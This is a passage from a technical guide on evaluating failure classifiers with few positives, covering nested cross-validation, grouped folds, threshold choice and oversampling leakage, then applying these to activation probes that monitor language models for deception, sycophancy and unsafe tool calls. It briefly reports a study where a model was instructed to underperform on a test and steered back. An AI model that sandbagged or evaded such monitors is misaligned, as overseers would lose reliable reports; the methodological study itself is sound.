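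**Bootstrap correction** reuses cross-validation scores instead of training more classifiers. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis proposed it in 2018, and Roth cites it as a way to get more reliable confidence intervals. The operator runs ordinary five-fold cross-validation for all 12 settings, with feature selection inside the folds, and keeps the table of 1,000 held-out scores for each setting. The correction then works on this table:

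1. Draw 1,000 rows at random with replacement.
2. Find the setting that performs best on the drawn rows.
3. Measure that setting's performance on the rows that were not drawn, about 37% of the log.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

The rows used to choose the setting are never used to score it, so the average is no longer inflated by a setting that won by luck. This takes 60 fits instead of the 245 needed for nesting, which matters if each fit takes hours. For a linear classifier on 1,000 runs, the saving hardly justifies the extra step, and nesting has the advantage of repeating the actual training. The correction also covers only the choice among the 12 settings in the table. If the operator had ranked the features on the whole log beforehand, all 12 columns would contain the same leak, and resampling their rows could not remove it.

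## Splitting and scoring when failures are few

Nested cross-validation divides the operator's ten failures twice. With five outer and four inner folds, this is what remains at each stage:

| Part of the log | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1,000 | 10 |
| Outer training part | 800 | 8 |
| Inner training part | 600 | 6 |
| Inner fold, for comparing settings | 200 | 2 |

The operator trains each candidate setting on six failures and scores it on two at a time, so the choice between settings depends on eight failures in all. An AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.20 with two failures and 0.10 with eight. If one setting has a true AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.75, the inner comparison picks the better one about 87% of the time when their scores have a correlation of 0.9, and about 70% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. The outer score already reflects these wrong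 choices, so it remains a fair estimate, but each wrong choice leaves the operator with a worse classifier.

One remedy is to compare fewer settings. Two that differ a lot are easier to tell apart than 12 that differ slightly.

With a fixed rule, the operator chooses the settings, say 20 features and one penalty, before looking at the log. There are then no settings to compare, so nesting is unnecessary. Every fit uses eight failures instead of six, and the number of fits falls from 245 to five. The rule may be poor, but it is still probably the safest choice, because with only ten failures the operator can barely tell good settings from bad ones.

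Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the results requires only more computing time. The estimate then no longer depends on one particular split, and repetition inside the outer training part can also make the choice of setting more stable. However, it adds no failures. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people are still only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people.

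More failures would help most, but at a failure rate of 1%, it takes 3,000 more runs to get from ten failures to 40, which halves the standard error. A weaker version of the system may fail more often. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied language models that make harmful calls to software tools, and they collected extra examples from compressed copies of the models. The copies gave more unsafe responses for two of the three models and fewer for the third. Bonás and colleagues used labels from the copies' responses to find directions in the original models' activations that made unsafe calls more or less likely. The effects of these directions differed by at most 1.8 percentage points from those of directions based on the originals' own labels. This is some support for training on failures from a weaker version. The detection rate should still come from the original system's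 own failures, since the weaker version may fail on different inputs.

### Stratified and grouped folds

If the operator randomly splits the 1,000 runs into five folds, ignoring the labels, there is a 47% chance that at least one fold gets no failures. With ten folds this is practically certain, because the only way to avoid it is for each fold to get exactly one failure. Detection rate and AUROC are undefined for a fold without failures. Forman and Scholz (2010) warn in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that some software silently skips such folds or records a zero. Stratification prevents such folds by distributing the failures evenly.

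Grouped folds keep all runs from one source, such as one prompt template, in the same fold. Runs from the same source resemble each other, so if some are in the training part and others in the held-out fold, the classifier can score well by recognising the source.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 per person. Their model predicted symptom severity. When they split the recordings at random, the model explained about 10% of the variation in severity ($R^2$ = 0.105). When they changed only the grouping, so that each person's recordings stayed in one fold, $R^2$ fell to −0.037, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

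Stratified and grouped folds conflict when failures are concentrated in a few templates. Suppose six of the ten failures come from one template, three from a second and one from a third. With grouped folds, failures can appear in at most three of the five folds, and holding out the first template leaves only four failures for training. Software can search for the most even division that keeps groups whole, but as Baygin and colleagues note, perfect stratification may be impossible. The operator could use three folds, with one of these templates in each.

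When keeping groups intact conflicts with spreading failures evenly across folds, grouping should usually come first. An uneven split makes the error estimate noisier, but splitting a group can bias it. But if the system will only receive the same templates, a random split is closer to how the operator will use the classifier.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that GroupKFold, a widely used function for grouped cross-validation, produces the same folds even when the rows are shuffled. An analyst could therefore run ten "repetitions" on the same folds and mistake their agreement for precision.

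If all ten failures come from one template, grouped cross-validation can't estimate the detection rate. The round that holds out that template has no failures to train on, and the other rounds have none to score.

### Two unsafe responses from one family

The validation set in *PRISM* had the same weakness. Bonás and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, to predict whether the model's response would contain an unsafe tool call. They trained the probes on one set of scenarios and chose the best layer on another, the validation set. The validation set had 2,560 responses from 16 scenarios, each run in five languages with 32 random seeds per language. The scenarios belonged to 11 families of related requests. Only two responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family.

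They chose the layer where the probe had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of its detection rate and the share of negatives it leaves unflagged. That layer's balanced accuracy of 96.9% and ordinary accuracy of 93.8% imply that the probe flagged both unsafe responses and 158 of the 2,558 safe ones. If it had missed one of the two unsafe responses, its balanced accuracy would have been about 72%, so a single response could decide which layer they chose.

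To measure the uncertainty, Bonás and colleagues drew 11 families at random with replacement and repeated this 10,000 times. In 3,491 of these resamples every response belonged to the same class, which leaves balanced accuracy undefined. This is the expected result when one family contains all the positives. Each draw misses that family with probability 10/11, so the chance of missing it 11 times is

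$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{11} \approx 0.350,$$

or about 3,505 resamples in 10,000. If the failures had come from three families, the figure would have been about 3%.

The other 6,509 resamples all contained the same two detected responses, so their detection rate was always 100%. An interval calculated from them reflects only how the false alarms varied. Bonás and colleagues warn that even a narrow interval would be weak evidence here, and that the choice of layer is less reliable for this model than for the others. Resampling single responses instead of families would have hidden much of the problem, because only about 14% of resamples would then have lacked an unsafe response.

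### Pooling scores or averaging over folds

After five rounds, the operator can pool all 1,000 held-out scores and calculate one AUROC, or calculate one AUROC per fold and average the five. Forman and Scholz show that the results can differ widely. In a text classification task with 38 positives, about 2.5% of the examples, the four folds had AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87. Their average was 0.92, but the AUROC of the pooled scores was 0.80.

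Each fold has its own classifier, and a score of 0.6 may be high for one and low for another. Pooling scores across folds compares positives scored by one classifier with negatives scored by another. Forman and Scholz therefore recommend averaging the per-fold results, unless the analyst also wants to test whether scores mean the same thing in every fold.

For the operator, averaging means comparing each failure with the 198 negatives in its own fold, which gives 1,980 pairs instead of 9,900. This loses little precision, because the ten failures limit it either way. But averaging is impossible when some folds contain only one class. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had this problem with voice recordings from 24 patients and eight healthy people. Holding out one person at a time leaves a single diagnosis in each fold, so they preferred pooled scores for such comparisons.

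Detection and false alarm rates are simpler to calculate. The operator totals the flagged failures and the false alarms over all folds, then divides the first total by the number of failures and the second by the number of negatives. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, must also be calculated from totals because it is undefined in a fold without alarms. In another example from Forman and Scholz, a classifier found ten of 16 positives without a false alarm but flagged nothing in one of four folds. Its F-measure, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.77 when calculated from the totals. Averaging only the three folds with alarms raised it to 0.89, since the four positives missed in the other fold no longer counted.

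### Why noise can score below 0.5

Correct cross-validation on noise should give a within-fold AUROC that averages 0.5 across logs, but individual logs vary a lot. With ten failures the standard error is about 0.09, so roughly one log in six would score below 0.41. If the split is repeated on one log, the average score settles on a value specific to that log, which may be well below 0.5.

This happens because the training part is whatever the held-out fold leaves behind. Take a useless feature whose average happens to be the same for failures and negatives in the whole log. With five equal folds, the gap in the training part must then be

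$$D_{-k} = -\tfrac{1}{4} D_k,$$

where $D_k$ is the gap in the held-out fold. If failures have higher values in the held-out fold, they have lower values in the training part. The classifier learns the wrong direction every time. Other logs have large gaps that point the same way in most folds and score above 0.5, so the scores balance out over many logs.

Pooling held-out scores across folds can bias the AUROC. One example is a classifier that ignores the features and outputs the share of failures in its training set. In leave-one-out cross-validation on 1,000 examples with 10 failures, it gives each held-out failure a score of 9/999 and each held-out negative 10/999. Every failure scores below every negative, so the pooled AUROC is 0. With five stratified folds, every training set has the same share of failures, so all scores are tied and the AUROC is 0.5.

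An AUROC of 0.35 therefore gives an operator no reason to reverse the classifier and report 0.65. The decision to reverse it would be based on the held-out labels.

### Thresholds set on the scored runs

The operator needs a threshold to report a detection rate, and choosing the one that performs best on the held-out scores tends to overstate performance. Suppose the scores are pure noise, so the true difference between detection rate and false alarm rate is zero at every threshold. If the operator picks the threshold with the largest measured difference, that difference will be about 18 percentage points on average with ten failures and about six with 100.

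Another habit is to lower the threshold until every failure is detected, then report 100% detection at the resulting false alarm rate. If a new failure comes from the same source as the ten used to set the threshold, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 11 scores. It has a 1/11 chance of scoring lowest and being missed, so the expected detection rate on new failures is 10/11, or 91%. If only two failures were used to set the threshold, the expected rate would be 67%.

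The operator can avoid both problems by setting the threshold from negatives alone. In each outer round, an inner cross-validation scores the 792 negatives in the training part, and the threshold is the score that 1% of them exceed. Only about eight negatives lie above it, so the false alarm rate on new runs will typically differ from 1% by about a third of a percentage point. Setting a separate threshold in each round also removes most of the difference in scale between the folds' classifiers before the operator adds up the alarms.

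### Copying failures before the split

Many analysts try to correct for rare positives by oversampling, which adds copies of the positives until the classes are the same size. A popular variant, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), adds artificial examples at random points between a positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. If the analyst oversamples before making the folds, copies of a held-out positive end up in the training data.

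In the operator's log, each failure would appear 99 times. A classifier that gives each run the label of its most similar training run would have an exact copy of nearly every held-out failure in its training data. Even if all the features were noise, it would detect almost 100% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The best documented case involves a public dataset of electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended before term. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies that used it, many with near-perfect results. They considered only three of the studies sound. They suspected 11 of oversampling before the split. Another eight had cross-validated only a subset of the data, and two had cut recordings into segments that might have landed on both sides of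 the split.

Balancing the classes requires adding 224 artificial positives, so about 85% of the positives in the balanced dataset are artificial, including those used for scoring.

Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 suspected studies using more than 50 kinds of features. Where a paper left out a detail, they chose the option that favoured its method. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) reports their conclusion that oversampling before cross-validation was the most likely cause of the near-perfect scores.

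The methodologically sound studies also make those scores hard to believe. One detected 68% of premature births and correctly classified 71% of term births. Another reached an AUROC of 0.60. The third had an accuracy of 89% on a subset where always predicting a term birth would have been 86% accurate.

Roth measured the effect on 206 datasets, cut down to various sizes:

| Rows | Increase in AUROC from oversampling |
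|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.212 |
| 200 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 |

At 50 rows, this is about twice the increase from picking the best of several models. In a separate comparison, SMOTE and plain copying had nearly the same effect, so using artificial examples instead of exact copies doesn't help.

Roth's description of the experiment is inconsistent. Roth writes in one passage that the oversampling was done before the split, and in another that the copies did not cross it. If the copies had stayed in the training part, the increase would not be leakage. But copying only the training rows is unlikely to raise an AUROC by 0.25, so the first description is more plausible.

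Roth also put duplicates of test rows into the training data. Decision trees gained the most from this, and logistic regression gained less than half as much by Roth's standardised measure. Linear classifiers can still gain from duplicates, because with the log's 4,096 features they can memorise every run.

To oversample correctly, the operator sets the held-out fold aside first and then copies failures only within the training part. Weighting is simpler because it makes no copies that could leak into the held-out fold. For a linear classifier fitted by adding up a penalty for each mistake, counting each failure 99 times has the same effect as training on 99 copies of it. Neither method adds information about what failures look like.

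### How much ten failures can show

Suppose a classifier detects all ten failures and nothing has leaked. An exact 95% interval contains every detection rate that is reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower limit is the rate $p$ at which ten detections out of ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69.$$

For other results, the lower limit is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed, and the upper limit is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a result at least as bad.

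| Failures detected | Detection rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The intervals for 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 overlap so much that the results are only weak evidence of which of two classifiers is better. Even a classifier that detects all 10 failures could have a true miss rate of three in ten.

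These intervals assume that the failures are independent, that they resemble the failures that will occur in service, and that one fixed classifier scored them all. Clustering breaks the first assumption. If the ten failures come from three templates, and the classifier detects either all the failures from a template or none, the result is effectively three out of three, and the interval runs from 29% to 100%. For the two unsafe responses in *PRISM*, even the interval from 16% to 100% is too narrow.

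Cross-validation violates the last assumption, since a different classifier scores each of the five folds and the classifiers' training data overlap. The usual 95% interval is the average of the five folds' scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$. For each of 1,833 datasets, Roth set aside half the data, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether this interval contained the AUROC on the half set aside. It did so only 55% of the time.

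| Interval from five fold scores | Share that contained the held-out AUROC |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 55% |
| Multiplier suited to five values (2.78 instead of 1.96) | 70% |
| 1.96 standard deviations, without dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ | 87% |

Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because the half set aside is no larger than the half used for cross-validation, so its AUROC is about as uncertain. Even if the five folds had been fully independent, the usual formula would have succeeded only about 76% of the time against such a noisy reference. This may also explain why Roth found nearly the same coverage for small and large datasets, since both sources of error shrink together as the dataset grows.

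The rest of the gap is plausibly due to dependence between the folds. Let $n$ be the number of examples and $m$ the number in each fold. The variance of the cross-validation error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on one example. The covariance $\omega$ is between two examples in the same fold, which share a classifier, and $\gamma$ is between examples in different folds, whose classifiers share training data. An error common to all folds moves every fold score by the same amount and leaves no trace in their spread. A single cross-validation therefore can't reveal how large $\gamma$ is. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data.

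In simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, standard cross-validation intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should. Roth's intervals missed it nine times as often as they should, partly because the reference value used for the true error was noisy. Neither result shows how the intervals perform with ten failures. The operator can report the counts with an exact interval and treat its width as the minimum uncertainty. If the failures cluster, the operator can base the interval on the number of independent groups.

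### Alarms when one run in a thousand fails

If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the classifier has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If one run in 1,000 fails, 100,000 runs contain 100 failures and 99,900 negatives. A classifier that detects 90% of failures and flags 1% of negatives would flag 90 of the failures and 999 of the negatives, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

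| Failure rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first row shows what an analyst would see after oversampling the test set until the classes were equal. If the precision comes from such a test set, or from one deliberately filled with failures, the operator has to recalculate it using the failure rate expected in service.

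At one failure in 1,000, the false alarm rate affects precision more than the uncertainty about detection does. If the true detection rate were 69% instead of 100%, precision would fall from 9% to 6%. To make half the alarms real at 90% detection, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. The log is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even zero false alarms among 990 negatives would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.37%, at which only about 20% of alarms would be real.

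A classifier with 8% precision can still be useful if alarms take little effort to check. A reviewer who reads every flagged run would look at about 1% of all runs and find 90% of the failures. But if each alarm shuts the system down, 11 of every 12 shutdowns would be unnecessary.

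## Choosing layers, features and thresholds for probes of language models

If the operator's system is a language model, the 4,096 numbers in the log can come from inside the model, and a classifier trained on them is called a probe. Building a probe involves more choices than building a gene-expression classifier, because the model computes new numbers at every layer and for every piece of text. The choice of layer usually inflates the score only a little, but using a handful of failures to pick individual neurons can inflate it as much as picking genes does.

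### How a probe is built

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer $\ell$ produces a vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$, which is a list of numbers, for each token $t$. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on this model to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They built the deception probe as follows:

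1. They took 306 true facts and wrote two versions of a short conversation about each. An opening instruction described the model as an honest assistant in one version and a deceptive one in the other. The deceptive versions were the positives.
2. They kept only the tokens of the assistant's reply, which was identical in both versions. The instruction contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", so its tokens would have given away the label.
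3. They chose a layer and combined the vectors of the kept tokens into one score per conversation.
4. They fitted a linear classifier.

If $M$ is the set of kept tokens and the probe averages over them, the score is

$$s = w \cdot a + b, \qquad a = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The weights $w$ can come from logistic regression or from subtracting the negatives' average vector from the positives' average vector. A monitor also needs a threshold on $s$. The labels can influence every one of these choices:

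| Choice | Common options | How the labels can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One of 32, or of 80 in a larger model | Keeping the layer with the best score |
| Tokens | End of the prompt, the reply, the whole conversation | Keeping the position with the best score |
| Pooling | Last token, average, maximum, learned weights | Comparing scores or fitting the weights |
| Inputs | Whole vector, some neurons, some learned features | Ranking inputs against the labels |
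| Penalty | A few strengths | Comparing scores |
| Threshold | Any value of $s$ | Maximising detections minus false alarms |
| What counts as a failure | Faulty input, wrong answer, a judge's verdict | Redefining failure after seeing what the probe predicts well |

No single pooling method was best for all three behaviours. On high-stakes conversations from a new source, averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the last token alone. For sycophancy, the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the averages did worst. The replies in that dataset followed a template, and honest and sycophantic ones differed mainly in their final words. An operator can sometimes choose a pooling method based on how the data were produced, without looking at any scores. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the methods by their scores, which enlarges the search.

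The definition of failure can matter more than any setting. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups. The same probes had an AUROC close to 0.5 when predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. This comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because Goel and colleagues trained them and chose their layers to detect corruption. A probe trained on wrong answers might do better. Still, a high score for detecting faulty input doesn't show that a probe can detect wrong answers.

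### Screening neurons and learned features

A neuron is a single unit of the network and outputs one number per token. Ranking 4,096 neurons against ten failures before making the folds is the same mistake as ranking genes against a few dozen tumours. If the neurons carry no information and are independent, the earlier formula gives an apparent AUROC of 0.999.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which offer even more candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection,

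$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed direction and $f_j(h)$ is its strength in this vector. Training makes most of the strengths zero. Each $f_j$ is a feature, and people can often describe what kind of text activates it. The training itself doesn't use failure labels. The risk comes when someone picks the features that best match the failures.

Suppose there are 65,536 such features, each active in 1% of runs whether or not the run fails, and independently of the others. By chance, about seven of them will be active in at least three of the operator's ten failures, and about 270 in exactly two. The operator keeps the seven and 13 of the 270, and raises an alarm when at least two of these 20 are active. This rule flags about 97% of the ten failures and 1.7% of the negatives. On new runs, it will flag only 1.7% of failures, the same rate as for negatives. Cross-validating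 the rule after choosing the features would not reveal the problem.

Choosing features by their descriptions avoids this leak, but descriptions can be a poor guide. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to do badly on a test, then strengthened or weakened 15 features they had chosen. The best feature restored 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature described as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text restored almost 22%, while one for achieving the best performance had no significant effect.

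A step that combines features can leak even more than one that selects them. Suppose the operator uses the whole log to subtract the negatives' average vector from the positives', scores every run along that direction, and only then makes the folds. With $p$ independent noise features, the classes lie apart by

$$\delta = \sqrt{p\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

standard deviations. For 4,096 features, this is about 20 with ten failures and 6.4 with 100, so the apparent AUROC is practically 1 in both cases. With 1,000 failures it is still 0.92. The direction is already a fitted classifier, so the operator is in effect scoring it on its own training examples. Correlation between a model's activations would make the false separation smaller.

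Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this error in *The Confidence Manifold*, which used probes to classify answers to questions as correct or incorrect. They first used partial least squares to reduce the vectors to the few directions that vary most closely with the labels, and they fitted this step on the training folds only.

### Picking one layer out of many

Choosing a layer is a much smaller search than building a probe from thousands of inputs, because the operator compares only a few dozen probes. The calculation for the operator's 12 settings also applies here. If every candidate has a true AUROC of 0.75 and failures make up 1% of runs, each estimate's standard error is about 0.090 with ten failures and 0.028 with 100. The highest of three independent scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 standard errors above it.

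| Failures | Gain from the best of 3 | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

With ten failures, the best of ten equally good probes would therefore seem to have an AUROC of about 0.89.

Layers are not independent candidates. Each one adds its output to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers contain much the same information. If every pair of $K$ scores has correlation $\rho$, the gain is

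$$c_K \,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times\;\text{standard error},$$

where $c_K$ is the average height of the highest of $K$ independent scores, in standard errors. For 32 layers, $c_K$ is about 2.07. At a correlation of 0.83, the best of 32 layers gains as much as the best of three independent candidates. At a correlation of 0.45, it gains as much as the best of ten.

Varying other settings enlarges the search. With 32 layers, three kinds of pooling, two ways of fitting the weights and three penalties, the operator can choose among 576 combinations. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best one gains about 0.12 with ten failures and 0.04 with 100. The scores would have to be much less correlated for this choice to bias the estimate as much as screening thousands of neurons does.

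The figures may be somewhat low for cross-validated scores. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their whole probing procedure on noise and compared the spread of the AUROCs with the exact variance for a useless classifier on a single test set,

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}.$$

For the operator's log, $\sigma_0$ is 0.092, close to the 0.090 used for the table. Hai and Li found that cross-validation widened the spread by a factor of 1.17 to 1.31, excluding a setup that duplicated examples. If the same factor applied to the log, the best of ten would gain 0.16 to 0.18. But the calculation also assumes that all candidates are equally good. When some layers are clearly better than others, luck has less influence on which one is selected, and the gain shrinks.

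A search can easily produce a false discovery. In Hai and Li's noise runs, at least one useless probe passed in 83% to 95% of batches of 24 tests at a nominal 5% level, partly because the tests did not account for the wider spread. Treating five reshuffled cross-validations of the same data as independent evidence let a single useless probe pass 22% to 37% of the time.

### Measured gains from choosing a layer

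Three studies compare choosing a layer on the data used for scoring with choosing it on other data. Cho and colleagues compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for two models, using the inner loop to choose the layer and the number of directions. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify properties of a word, such as its last letter. They chose the layer for each test fold from the scores on the other folds, then compared the result with the best layer's score. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing among these networks' layers raises the same problem, although they are not language models.

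| Source | Data for scoring | Difference made by the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers | +0.005 and −0.026 in AUROC |
| Acharya and colleagues | 800 examples per task | 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy |
| Jeon and colleagues | 159 to 2,600 recordings, in two datasets from only two or four people | 0.034 on average, up to 0.191, in AUROC or accuracy |

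The two differences from Cho and colleagues have opposite signs, so at most one of them can be due to optimism. With about 800 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of roughly 0.006. If the sampling errors in the layers' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, picking the best of 28 layers would inflate the estimate by about 0.004, which is also a small effect.

It also fits the second study. With 800 examples, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and if the accuracies of 12 layers have a correlation of 0.9, the best layer would gain 0.8 points from selection alone. The method Acharya and colleagues used also takes little computation, because an analyst can reuse scores that cross-validation has already produced. It separates selection from testing slightly less completely than nesting does if the probes behind those scores trained partly on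 the fold being tested.

The brain recordings gave larger gains. For each network, Jeon and colleagues compared the highest test score $M_s^{\text{test}}$ of any layer $s$ with the test score of the layer $\hat{s}$ that did best on separate validation data:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}.$$

This difference can never be negative, even if choosing on the test set does no harm on average. Part of it can also be a real improvement when the test set identifies good layers more reliably than the validation set does. One of the three datasets had 2,600 test recordings but only 520 validation recordings.

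The other two datasets probably explain much of the spread. One had 159 test recordings from four people and the other had 1,152 from two, so the test sets contained far less independent evidence than their sizes suggest. In the four-person dataset, choosing the layer on validation data lowered one network's score by 0.145. Choosing this way also reversed the conclusion in 9 of 36 comparisons, where an intermediate layer had appeared to beat the final one but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the final one.

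None of these comparisons had as few as ten positives, so the expected gain of 0.08 to 0.14 for the operator's log comes from the arithmetic. But the measurements support the same pattern of larger gains with less independent data.

### How researchers choose layers and thresholds

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had a problem similar to the operator's, with 8,192 numbers per example but only 100 examples. He gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. In 42 cases the model responded with a request for clarification instead of an answer. The probe had to predict these requests from the last token of the prompt.

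He tested every fourth layer with five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty in an inner loop. He also shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 onward, the score with the real labels beat all 200 scores with shuffled labels. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The choice of layer was not nested, so the reported balanced accuracy of 0.866 is the highest of about 20 scores. The resulting bias is probably small, because all the layers tested from 36 to 76 scored between 0.83 and 0.87, and a score in that range has a standard error of about 0.036. To test the best layer properly, an analyst can take the highest score across layers in each of the 200 shuffles and compare 0.866 with those maxima. This requires no additional fits if every layer uses the same shuffled labels.

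The labels are a weaker point. A panel of language models classified which responses sought clarification, and their agreement on the unmodified prompts was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. An operator with ten failures should settle disputed labels before seeing any probe scores, since relabelling one failure removes a tenth of the positives.

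Choosing the layer on training data alone avoids reusing the test set. For each behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, keeping both versions of a conversation in the same fold. They chose layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy. They report that McKenzie and colleagues, who built probes for high-stakes conversations, also chose their layer by cross-validated accuracy on training data, selecting layer 31 of 80 in a larger model.

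Testing probes on new datasets can still leave a small search over probes. Bajwa and Poesio report the scores of five probes on each new dataset. For deception, the scores ranged from 0.571 to 0.722 on the two new datasets combined. A reader who quotes only the 0.722 is again choosing the best of several probes on the test data, though the resulting bias should be small with 796 examples.

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) compared layers, four kinds of pooling and three penalties for five models, using cross-validation on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions. He then tested the best combination for each model on 152 functions from other software projects. The AUROCs of these combinations averaged 0.840 in cross-validation and 0.814 on the held-out functions. Choosing the combinations by their cross-validation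 scores could plausibly explain the drop of 0.027, but so could chance, because one held-out score has a standard error of about 0.035 and all five models used the same functions.

Other studies report the same score they used to choose a probe. Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets, to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. They chose the best layer for each training set on one dataset and reported AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that same dataset. A random probe at the same layer as one of their probes scored 0.517. This comparison shows that the probe's direction matters, but controlling for the search over layers would have required using the best random probe across all 80. However, they then tested the six chosen probes on other datasets.

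Goel and colleagues also report the cross-validation score of the best layer. Their scores are above 0.98, and AUROC cannot exceed 1, so if the true AUROC was 0.98, choosing the best layer could have inflated the estimate by at most 0.02.

Hai and Li mostly avoided searching for the best layer by using the middle layer of every model. This rule adds no leakage but can reduce performance. When they scanned every layer of two small models on mixed text, the best layer outperformed the last by 0.009 to 0.060, although some of that advantage may be luck.

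Choosing a threshold can also bias the error estimate. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, a rule that exaggerates performance when failures are few. Goel and colleagues applied this rule to held-out scores by default. They also tried setting the threshold so that 1% of the clean examples exceeded it, which requires no examples of failures.

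None of these studies ranked thousands of neurons or learned features against a few failures before splitting the data. We can therefore only infer, from the arithmetic and the gene-expression results, that doing so would greatly inflate a failure probe's estimated performance.

### Measuring template leakage

Researchers often generate probe data from templates, so many examples differ by only a few words. Hai and Li inserted pairs of words such as "man" and "woman" into 340 sentence contexts and kept all sentences from one context in the same fold. They also ran random and grouped folds on identical data, a comparison they call a "leakage meter". It measures

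$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{grouped}}.$$

A higher score with random folds than with grouped folds suggests that the probe gains from recognising contexts it was trained on. The comparison is of little use when the grouped score is already at its maximum. Hai and Li's probes reached 1.000 with grouped folds whenever every sentence contained a marked word, so they could not have scored higher with random folds.

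Paired examples can also hide a leak. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If random folds separate them, the closest training example to a held-out sentence has the opposite label, which may lower the score. This loss could cancel a gain from repeated material and leave a gap near zero. Keeping pairs together in both kinds of fold removes the loss.

Leakage could have made the probe in Goel and colleagues' study look more accurate on arithmetic problems than it was. Each problem had two corrupted versions that differed only in a request for a confidence rating. If both versions were in the probe's data, random folds could put one in training and the other in the test fold, with the same label. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that near-duplicates might leak and repeated the analysis with whole problems held out. They report that detection still worked.

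The right group depends on what examples share. Cho and colleagues grouped by question, Acharya and colleagues by word and Wiryadi by software project.

### Probes that fail on new kinds of data

A probe can have an accurate score on one kind of data and still fail on another. The total drop has two parts:

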